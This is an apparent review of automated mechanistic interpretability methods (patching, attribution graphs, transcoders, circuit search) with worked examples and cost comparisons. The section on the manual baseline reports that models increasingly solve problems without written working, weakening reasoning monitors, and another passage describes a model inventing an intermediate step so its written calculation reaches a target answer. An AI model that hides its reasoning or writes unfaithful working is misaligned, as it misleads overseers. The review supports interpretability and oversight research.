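# Automated mechanistic interpretability in near real time: methods, costs and evidence of reliability

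## What these pipelines do and what near real time means

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's output by the computations inside the network. A language model learns its strategies from training on text rather than being programmed line by line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), these strategies lie in the billions of computations the model performs for every word. Researchers have mostly worked through those computations by hand, one prompt at a time. An automated pipeline uses software, usually including a second language model, to find the parts of the computation that mattered for an output, label them and test the result. If the pipeline is fast enough, it produces the explanation while the model is still writing or soon afterwards.

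### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and outputs one new token at a time. It converts each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between token positions. In the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", only attention can carry information computed at "Dallas" to the position of "is", where the model produces the next token. The MLP block processes each position separately, using neurons, units that each compute a single number.

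The attention and MLP blocks each add their output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as *r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is what attention adds at layer *i* and *m*ᵢ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and the model does one for each new token. The numbers the model computes at each layer and position are its activations. Anyone with the model's weights can record all of them, but it is hard to find out what they stand for.

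### From neurons to features

Many neurons are polysemantic, which makes the neuron a difficult unit of explanation even though it seems the natural one. A single neuron may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. The usual explanation is superposition, which Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues summarise as networks representing more concepts than they have neurons, so that some neurons have to represent several concepts.

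A sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on recorded activations, is meant to undo the sharing. It converts an activation vector *x* into a much longer vector *f* = *g*(*Wx* + *b*), where the function *g* leaves most entries at zero. A second matrix then rebuilds *x* from the remaining entries. Training favours an accurate rebuild and penalises nonzero entries. Each entry of *f* is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept, such as Texas. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so the features start out unnamed.

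An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but following a computation also requires knowing how one state leads to the next. A transcoder helps with this by learning to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using the same kind of sparse features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP blocks with such features to build a replacement model, a simplified copy whose parts people can try to interpret. With their largest transcoder, the copy of a small 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. When they study a single prompt, they therefore add an error term wherever the copy and the original differ. The copy then matches the original exactly, but the error terms have no interpretation, so any part of the computation that passes through them remains unexplained.

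This machinery may not all be necessary. Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They read each neuron's activation before the MLP block mixed it into the block's output, and they used a better estimate of influence than earlier work had. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost completely, which made the circuit about as small as those built from SAE features. "Feature" is therefore now used loosely for either a neuron or a learned direction, whichever unit the analyst takes to represent one concept.

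### Circuits, explanations and faithfulness

A circuit is a small part of the model's computation, made up of features and the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. To find one, a pipeline needs attributions, which are estimates of how much each feature contributed to later features or to the output. The simplest estimate multiplies a feature's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the output score (the logit) changes as the activation changes. A feature with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 is estimated to contribute 1 to the logit. An explanation is the final description that a person reads, for example "the model retrieves Texas from Dallas, and then the capital of Texas".

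Such a sentence can be plausible, meaning how convincing it sounds, without being faithful, meaning how closely it matches the computation that produced the output. The two-step account of the Dallas prompt is plausible even before anyone has examined the model's internals. But it would be false for a model that had memorised "Austin" as the stock continuation, even though that model would output the same word. What models write about their own work can also be plausible but unfaithful. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, worked backwards from a target answer, making up the value of an intermediate step so that the written calculation would reach that answer.

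For circuits, researchers can put a number on faithfulness. They leave the circuit *C* running, hold everything outside it at average activations, and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is some measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, *M* is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every unit held at its average. If this logit difference is 4 for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0 for the fully averaged model, the faithfulness is 0.9. Faithfulness measures the circuit and not the label someone later gives it, so a circuit can score 0.9 even if its label is wrong.

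### Six steps from prompt to explanation

A full pipeline has to choose units, estimate their influence, prune, group, name and test. The Dallas prompt has become the standard demonstration because answering it correctly requires an intermediate fact that the prompt doesn't state.

The units have varied with the model. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million transcoder features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Arora and colleagues used the plain neurons of Llama. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used ready-made transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google.

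The next step is to measure how much each unit influences the output. The direct method is to change one unit, run the model again and compare the outputs, which takes a run for every unit. Gradients give an estimate for all units at once. The method that Arora and colleagues prefer needs a single backward pass (which carries gradients from the output back towards the input), whereas the common alternative took ten in their set-up. The result for one prompt is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose edges estimate how much each feature added to the next. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt to make these sums exact. As a result, the graph can show that information travelled from "Dallas" to "is", but not why attention moved it there.

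A raw graph is unreadable because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute little. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes to about a tenth, while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph accounts for by only 20%. This still tends to leave hundreds of nodes. Patel and colleagues pruned harder and reduced the graph for the Dallas prompt to 42 features.

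Grouping collects features that play a similar role into a supernode. In Llama, tracing returned 257 neurons for the Dallas prompt. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The resulting diagram omits the other 234 neurons.

The names come mainly from the passages of text on which a feature is strongly active and the output tokens it makes more likely. A label such as "say Austin" is based on output tokens. Naming can come before or after grouping. Patel and colleagues have a language model describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline that runs from tracing to written labels without a human annotator, forms the groups from numerical data and then describes them.

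So far the pipeline has produced a hypothesis about the replacement model, which researchers test by intervening in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it output words that were not capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the best single piece of evidence for the two-step account, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", however, so the model uses a shortcut as well as the route through Texas, and the explanation "it retrieves Texas, then the capital"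 is accurate but incomplete.

### The manual baseline, and why anyone wants to beat it

Reading one attribution graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours. The figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours; Patel and colleagues cite it as the time for annotating a graph fully. It is an untimed estimate by experts using their own tool, and it leaves out the intervention tests, which can take longer. It also describes the cases that went well. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures took as long as the successes, one useful explanation would require four to eight hours of work, although people probably abandon a hopeless graph sooner.

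Hours are too long if the purpose is to oversee a model at work. Usually, a second AI system reads the model's actions and written reasoning so that it can stop the model before it does harm. But written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, without any written working. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.

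The reasoning a model writes down may be wrong even when its answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, found that this happens often, and more often on harder problems, even though nothing in the setting pushed the models to hide their reasoning. The study also cites a result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that puts an upper bound on how many sequential steps a transformer can compute without writing any of them out. A two-step lookup like the Dallas one is well below that bound and fits in a single forward pass.

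### Three time scales

An explanation counts as near real time if it arrives during generation or within seconds to a few minutes afterward. Time spent on preparation that later explanations can reuse is excluded. This definition combines three different measures of time.

The shortest of the three time scales is a single token, on which a model serving users spends perhaps tens of milliseconds. That is enough time to read activations, pass them through an existing SAE and look up stored feature names. It is also enough to run a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the activations, but someone has to choose that property beforehand. Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing features and graphs, distinguishes supervised methods, which test a given hypothesis, from unsupervised ones, which can generate hypotheses. Attribution graphs are unsupervised, but they need gradients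 for many nodes and calls to another language model for the names. They therefore fit the second time scale, the conversational turn, which allows seconds or minutes. The third covers work done in advance, such as training a transcoder.

| Step | In advance | Within one turn | Within one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose units | Train an SAE or transcoder, or settle on neurons | – | Read which features are active |
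| Estimate influence | – | Compute the graph for one output token | – |
| Prune | – | Drop weak nodes and edges | – |
| Group | Group features that behave alike across a dataset | Group features by their role in this prompt | Look up stored groups |
| Name | Describe single features | Name the groups in the light of the prompt | Look up stored names |
| Test | Try interventions on sample prompts | Suppress or swap groups and rerun the model | – |

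The middle column allows less time than it appears to, because an attribution graph usually explains one output token and a reply may run to hundreds. A pipeline that has to keep pace with a conversation must therefore also select which tokens to graph.

Advance preparation keeps the cost of each analysis low only while it stays valid. Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder, the variant they use, can carry a significant up-front cost, which they spread over all the graphs they later compute with it. Neurons need no such training, but they do need descriptions. For Llama, these came from an earlier project that had a language model write 20 candidates per neuron and kept the best. Once developers train the model further, its activations change, and an SAE or a set of descriptions made for the old version may no longer fit. If a model changes every few weeks, the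 cost of analysing it should therefore include part of the preparation.

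## Finding a circuit with fewer runs of the model

Running the model again for each part being tested is too slow for a pipeline that must return a result within one conversational turn. Researchers instead use gradient estimates, which need as few as three passes through the model but are sometimes badly wrong. Much of the work since 2023 has focused on finding out when these estimates fail and correcting them while keeping them fast.

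### Activation patching

The direct method is activation patching. It replaces one activation with the value that the model computed on a different prompt, and measures the change in the output. Suppose researchers want to know which components carry the name of the city in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They need a second prompt with the same form and a different answer, such as "The capital of the state containing Oakland is". By convention the first prompt is "clean" and the second "corrupted", although there is nothing wrong with the second. They also need an output measure *m*, for instance the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". A test then takes four steps:

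1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record *m*.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite one activation with its stored value, and let the later layers recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Subtract the *m* of step 2 from the *m* of step 3.

If *m* drops from 4 to 1, the activation carried much of the information that distinguishes Dallas from Oakland. If *m* stays at 4, either the activation made no difference on this prompt or another component compensated for the change. The results of steps 1 and 2 can be reused, so testing each further activation takes only one more run.

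Some researchers overwrite activations with zeros instead, so they don't need a second prompt. But zeros can put the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text, and the model may then fail even if the activation was irrelevant.

The number of tests depends on which units are tested. GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, is still the model most often studied in this field. It has 12 layers, each with one MLP block and an attention block of 12 heads that work in parallel. Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so each component reads the sum of what earlier components wrote and is connected to all of them. A head has three connections to each earlier component, because it reads the stream separately for its query, its key and its value. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value is the information it passes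 on. To patch a single connection, researchers give the receiving component the sender's corrupted output, while all other components still get the clean one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, so testing each one separately takes 32,491 runs.

Finer units require far more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers also have to repeat the runs for many pairs of prompts, since a single pair may not be typical of the behaviour.

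### ACDC, the first automated search

In 2023, circuit research was mostly manual. Researchers picked a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, decided on the units, and then patched again and again until there was little left to remove. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It begins with the graph of all connections and works backwards from the output. At each component it goes through the incoming connections one at a time:

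- It replaces the connection's activation with the corrupted value, and does the same for all the connections it has already removed.
- It compares the resulting output probabilities with those of the intact model. The yardstick is the KL divergence, a number that is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart.
- If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it restores the connection.

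With a threshold of τ = 0.01 and a current divergence of 0.020, for example, ACDC drops a connection if removing it raises the divergence to 0.025, but keeps it if removing it raises the divergence to 0.040. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces less of the behaviour.

One of the test prompts was "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. For this behaviour, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already identified by hand. It was less dependable elsewhere. ACDC tests each connection in a model from which it has already removed others, so the order of the tests can change the circuit, and in one experiment it did. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when the replacement values came from corrupted inputs but found the exact circuit when they were zeros. It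 also returns only a list of connections, so people still had to work out what the components did.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, ran ACDC on GPT-2 for the field's standard task, indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence that introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and ends at "John gave a drink to". It has to continue with "Mary". The search took 99 minutes, or about a fifth of a second for each of the 32,491 connections, so it is slow mainly because it needs so many runs of the model.

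### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, predicts the result of each patch from a gradient. Let *a* be the clean value of one activation and *a*′ its corrupted value, and treat *m* as a function of this activation alone. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

*m*(*a*′) = *m*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a* + higher-order terms

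Moving *m*(*a*) to the left-hand side and dropping the higher-order terms leaves the estimate:

effect = *m*(*a*′) − *m*(*a*) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

The gradient is evaluated at the clean value. An activation is usually a vector, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If patching would change two entries by −1 and 0.5, and their gradients are 2 and 1, the estimated effect is (−1 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = −1.5.

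Three passes give these quantities for the entire model. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every *a*′, and a forward pass on the clean prompt gives every *a*. One backward pass from *m* gives every gradient, because the chain rule uses each layer's derivative to compute the derivative for the layer before it. For a connection from *u* to *v*, the estimate multiplies the change in *u*'s output by the gradient with respect to *v*'s input. That input is a sum of the senders' outputs, so the same change has the same effect whichever sender it comes from, and one gradient works for all the connections that end at *v*. Each pass takes longer in a larger model, but the number of passes stays at three.

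Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). It identified circuits better than ACDC, even though it only approximates the quantity that ACDC measures, possibly because EAP scores every connection in the intact model, so its scores do not depend on the order in which connections are removed. They recommended running EAP first, then ACDC on the connections that remain.

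Kramár and colleagues also use the estimate as a filter. They sort all nodes from highest to lowest estimated effect and apply real patching in that order, so finding the strongest hundred takes somewhat more than a hundred runs instead of billions. Real patching exposes any node whose score was too high, but it misses nodes whose effects were wrongly estimated as near zero, because those are too far down the list to be tested. To bound this risk, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining nodes together and check that the output barely changes.

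The highest-scoring connections may not join up to form a path from the prompt to the output. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to build the circuit backwards from the output. The method repeatedly adds the strongest connection leading into the part already built, then deletes whatever has no path from the input. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, trying sizes of up to 5% of all connections. The study repeated this search for many saved versions of models in training, which would have been impractical if every connection had needed its own run of the model.

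### Where the gradient misleads

Attribution patching uses a gradient, which describes the effect of a small change in an activation, but patching often changes the activation a lot. Suppose an output measure depends on one activation as *m*(*a*) = tanh(3*a*), which is steep around *a* = 0 and almost flat at *a* = 2, where it is just below 1. If patching moves *a* from 2 to 0, the true change is tanh(0) − tanh(6), or about −1. The derivative is 3(1 − tanh²(3*a*)), which at *a* = 2 is only about 0.000074. Multiplying it by the step of −2 gives a predicted change of about −0.00015, so attribution patching would make the activation look irrelevant even though the whole output measure depends on it.

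This often happens in attention heads. A head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token hardly reacts to a small change in a query or key, but a large change can redirect its attention. In Pythia-12B, an open research model, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the effects that attribution patching missed came from queries and keys.

Using the gradient at the corrupted value instead does not help. At *a* = 0 the derivative is 3, which predicts a change of −6. The exact change equals the step multiplied by the average gradient between the two values, and gradients at a few points are enough to approximate that average.

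| Gradient used for tanh(3*a*), with *a* moving from 2 to 0 | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| At the clean value, *a* = 2 | −0.00015 |
| At the corrupted value, *a* = 0 | −6 |
| Average over 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 | −0.41 |
| Average over 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 | −0.99 |
| True change | −1.00 |

Hanna and colleagues added this kind of average, known as integrated gradients, to edge attribution patching and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that the model's computation starts from) in five proportions, run the model on each blend and average the five gradients. They space the blends as in the third row, which includes the clean end of the path but not the corrupted end. On this example, this spacing recovers less than half of the true change, but the estimate is nearly 3,000 times as large as the one from the clean value alone, so the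 activation would no longer drop out of the ranking.

The same five blends serve all connections, so the total is six forward and five backward passes, instead of two and one. In theory this makes the method about five times slower, but *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that it took about one and a half times as long as plain EAP. Blending prompts also does not move the activations inside the model along straight lines, so even an average over very many blends would not be exact. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which traced circuits through SAE features, blended the activations themselves. That takes longer because the work grows with the number of layers, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as their own version.

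Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the output measure. When the model runs unaltered on the clean prompt, both its divergence from itself and the gradient are zero, so plain attribution patching gives every connection a score of zero. The gradient is not zero on a blended prompt.

To check the estimates, Hanna and colleagues also measured the true effects by patching the connections of GPT-2 Small on six tasks. The EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, always higher than the plain scores, but their errors were not consistently smaller. In practice, EAP-IG helped most with the top 50 or so connections, where it agreed better with real patching. This helped on subject–verb agreement, where circuits built from the plain scores reproduced none of the behaviour until they contained 1,000 connections. The plain scores had undervalued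 the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which the circuit needs to work. On indirect object identification, measured by logit difference, circuits built from either estimate levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those built from real patching soon passed 0.8.

The estimate can also miss a part whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose an activation raises *m* by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.05. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues break up such cancellations by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. For a model with 80 layers, this adds 80 backward passes. Their remedy for saturated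 attention adds less computation than two forward passes for all queries and keys together. It recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query and key and uses the gradient only from there on.

EAP-IG remains in use. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which locates circuits in order to edit a model's knowledge, uses it because plain gradients often produced broken circuits that lacked important intermediate components.

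### Relevance patching

Averaging repairs the gradient by computing more of them. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep to two forward passes and one backward pass and change what the backward pass computes. Their method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

effect ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ρ

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks. It distributes the output score backwards over each layer's inputs in such a way that the total stays the same from layer to layer. In practice, the programmer tells the software to treat certain quantities as constants during the backward pass. The rules for a transformer are short:

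- **Linear layers:** the ordinary gradient applies.
- **Normalisation:** transformers repeatedly divide the residual stream by a measure of its own size or spread. The rule holds this divisor constant.
- **Activation functions:** a typical MLP neuron outputs *x* · Φ(*x*), where Φ rises from 0 to 1. The rule holds Φ(*x*) constant, so the coefficient is the ratio of output to input and no longer the local slope.
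- **Gates:** some models multiply two computed values. If these are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but gradient times value credits each of them with 6, or 12 in total. The rule halves both amounts.
- **Attention:** the rule holds the attention weights constant, which turns a head into a fixed weighted sum of its inputs.

The idea behind the activation-function rule, applied to tanh(3*a*), is to assume that the output shrinks in proportion to the input. At *a* = 2 the output is almost exactly 1, so the ratio of output to input is 0.5. If patching moves *a* from 2 to 0, the rule correctly predicts a change of −1. But if patching moves *a* only from 2 to 1, the rule predicts −0.5, while the true change is −0.005.

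The attention rule has a different drawback. It holds the attention weights constant, so changes to queries and keys have no effect and the method assigns them no importance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the rule but did not use it in their experiments. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to relevance patching with ordinary gradients through the attention weights, and may not hold for a pipeline that freezes attention.

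The main experiment used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, in which the corrupted prompt swapped the two names. For each of the eight models, the researchers correlated the estimates from attribution patching and relevance patching with the effects of real patching. The table gives the results for four of the models, with attribution patching first.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
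|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching does much better than attribution patching on the MLP blocks of the GPT-2 models. On GPT-2 Large, attribution patching did no better for these blocks than random scores would have. For attention outputs there was often little to improve. The last row is worrying for anyone who wants to explain a current model, because even relevance patching reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A correlation of 0.62 accounts for less than 40% of the variation in the true effects. One model is not enough to tell whether size was the cause, but the near-perfect figures for GPT-2 may not hold for models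 with 7 billion parameters or more. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, so it would be just as high if every estimate were doubled.

On SAE features in Pythia-70M, relevance patching found circuits for subject–verb agreement that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using roughly a tenth as many backward passes. Arora and colleagues also used relevance patching for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

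### Cheaper runs, regression and guided search

Some methods avoid gradients. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapts one of these, contextual decomposition, to transformers. The method splits an activation into a "relevant" part β and an "irrelevant" part γ that add up to the original. To measure one attention head's contribution, it sets β to the head's output minus its average output, and γ to the average. It then carries both parts forward through the layers. A linear layer transforms each part separately. Wherever the model multiplies activations, as attention does with queries and keys, only the product of the two relevant parts counts as relevant. The head's score is the size of β relative to γ at the destination.

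No step depends on a local slope, so the method cannot miss a head because of a flat region, as gradient methods can. The two parts also always add up exactly. But the way the method splits products is a convention. It assigns the product of a relevant query and an irrelevant key to γ, although patching the head would change this term too. Hsu and colleagues report that the method took seconds where ACDC took hours, but plain EAP was about as fast in the same tests. Their circuits contain only attention heads, not MLP blocks or individual connections, and the score does not distinguish heads that help the answer from heads that hinder it.

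Wang and colleagues kept ACDC's search but reduced the time and memory each run needs by storing numbers with fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 32 throughout the model ruins the search, because the effect of removing one connection is often smaller than the smallest difference the format can represent, so it rounds to zero. Agreement with the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification fell from 0.98 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Their method, PAHQ, keeps 32 bits for the attention head under test and uses 8 bits for the other heads. It cut the 99-minute run to just under 21 minutes and memory use from 6.2 to 4.2 gigabytes. Most of the speedup depends on loading the next head's precise weights while the GPU is still processing the rest; without this overlap the run took 94 minutes. Agreement with the hand-found circuit stayed at 0.96, but faithfulness dropped from 0.92 to 0.85.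 PAHQ still tests one connection at a time, as ACDC does, so a model of GPT-2's size takes 21 minutes, which is far too long for a conversation.

Learned masks are slower still. They attach an adjustable gate to each component or connection and train the gates, rewarding circuits that are small and reproduce the model's output. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the learned-mask method Edge Pruning needed more than three hours and 33 gigabytes for 3,000 training steps on GPT-2. Its circuit matched the full model much more closely than PAHQ's did, with a KL divergence of about 0.2 against 0.83. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains for 500 rounds on 150 to 200 examples, and *S^3martCirc* (2026) alternates between learning which components matter and learning what role each one plays. The gates must be retrained for every new behaviour, so learned masks suit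 a careful study better than a live explanation.

CircuitLasso, the method of Yin and colleagues, needs neither patches nor backward passes. It runs the model once on each of many ordinary inputs, records the activations in a matrix *X*, and uses linear regression to predict each component from the components before it:

minimise ‖*X* − *A*ᵀ*X*‖² + λ‖*A*‖₁

The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalises nonzero coefficients in *A*, so only the strongest dependencies remain, and these form the circuit. On 17 tasks with a known or previously studied circuit, CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds on average, compared with 33.7 for EAP and 49.1 for EAP-IG. It got 3.16 connections wrong per task, compared with 3.61 for EAP and 2.98 for EAP-IG, and about four in five of its errors were missed connections. CircuitLasso was also faster on SAE features in a larger model. It took 107 seconds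 to select the features that mattered for a classification task in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 908 for the patching-based procedure of Marks and colleagues.

CircuitLasso's regression does not provide evidence of cause and effect. Two features can rise and fall together because the same sentences contain both, without one affecting the other. In GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, which Yin and colleagues attribute to coincidences in the text. They warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. The coefficients are also averages over the dataset. Weighting them by the activations on one prompt would be very fast once the regression is done, but could still miss anything unusual in how the model handled that prompt.

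Hierarchical search is meant to avoid examining most of the graph. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) compute an attribution graph over transcoder features and merge closely linked features into clusters, then clusters into larger clusters. A second neural network predicts which clusters belong to the circuit, and the search looks inside only those. On modular arithmetic in GPT-2 Small, they report that their method took 180 seconds and ACDC took 2,340. ACDC ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters. The largest model they tested their method on was Llama-70B, where the circuit retained 82% of the model's accuracy.

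These figures may be unreliable. The paper gives the time for the 70-billion-parameter model as 28,400 seconds (about eight hours) in one table and as 28.4 hours in another. It also reports that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 Small took four hours, which is too short to have covered every subset of several thousand features. Even if the figures are right, the method leaves out the attention circuits, and its transcoders fail to account for 15–20% of the variance in the activations. The network that guides the search has to be trained on circuits already found by hand or by exhaustive search on small models. Uddin and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit with 347 nodes and 8,923 connections may be too large for a person to understand.

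### The second prompt

The need for a corrupted prompt may be a bigger obstacle to live use than the number of passes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and both common forms of EAP-IG need a corrupted prompt aligned with the original. Relevance patching, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it, also needs one. Benchmarks supply such pairs, but a user's message comes without a corrupted version.

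A person or another language model would have to write the counterpart prompt, and the choice determines what the circuit explains. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" reveals the components that represent the city, while replacing "capital" with "governor" would reveal those that represent the question about it. Any component that behaves identically on the original and the counterpart gets a score of zero, even if it is essential. For a long, free-form request, it may be unclear what the counterpart should be.

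The simplest way to avoid needing a second prompt is to set *a*′ to zero. The estimate is then the activation times its gradient, with the sign reversed. Zero is an unnatural value for a whole attention head, which was the original objection to overwriting activations with zeros. It is normal for an SAE or transcoder feature, however, since almost all of these features are inactive on any given token. Attribution graphs for single prompts are built on such features, so they can be used to estimate what each active feature contributed compared with when it is absent.

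## Building, grouping and naming the graph for one prompt

Attribution patching ranks the parts of a model by their effect on the output, but it does not show how those parts work together. An attribution graph also estimates how much each feature contributed to every later feature, so a reader can follow the computation from "Dallas" to "Austin". Software can build the graph without help if its users accept several approximations, but it still has dozens to thousands of unnamed nodes. Three methods published in 2026 group and name these nodes automatically, and they group the nodes for the Dallas prompt quite differently.

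### A linear copy of the model

Ameisen and colleagues start with a cross-layer transcoder they have already trained. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A feature's preactivation is the dot product of the residual stream with a vector learned for that feature. If the preactivation exceeds a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 88 active features per token on average and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 235 features and 21.7%.

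For each prompt they then build a copy of the model that is almost linear. Transcoder features replace the MLP blocks, with fixed error terms for whatever they miss, and both the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors keep the values they had when the original model read the prompt. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so every preactivation is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is the weight of one edge:

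edge weight from *s* to *t* = *a*ₛ · *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of the source feature, and *w*ₛₜ is how much the target's preactivation rises for each unit of that activation. This weight covers all direct routes from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and attention heads. Routes through other features are represented by separate edges.

In an example with invented numbers, a single attention head connects a "Texas" feature at the position of "Dallas" to a "say Austin" feature at the position of "is". The head's attention from "is" to "Dallas" is 0.5, and with full attention it would pass on 0.8 units for each unit of activation, so *w* is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the Texas feature has an activation of 5, its edge to "say Austin" has a weight of 5 × 0.4 = 2. An edge of 1.5 from "say a capital" and one of −0.5 from an error term bring the preactivation of "say Austin" to 3.

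The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Error terms have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features.

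The error terms make the copy's output match the original model's exactly, but only on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges further away. The copy may also compute the same output differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly different after that.

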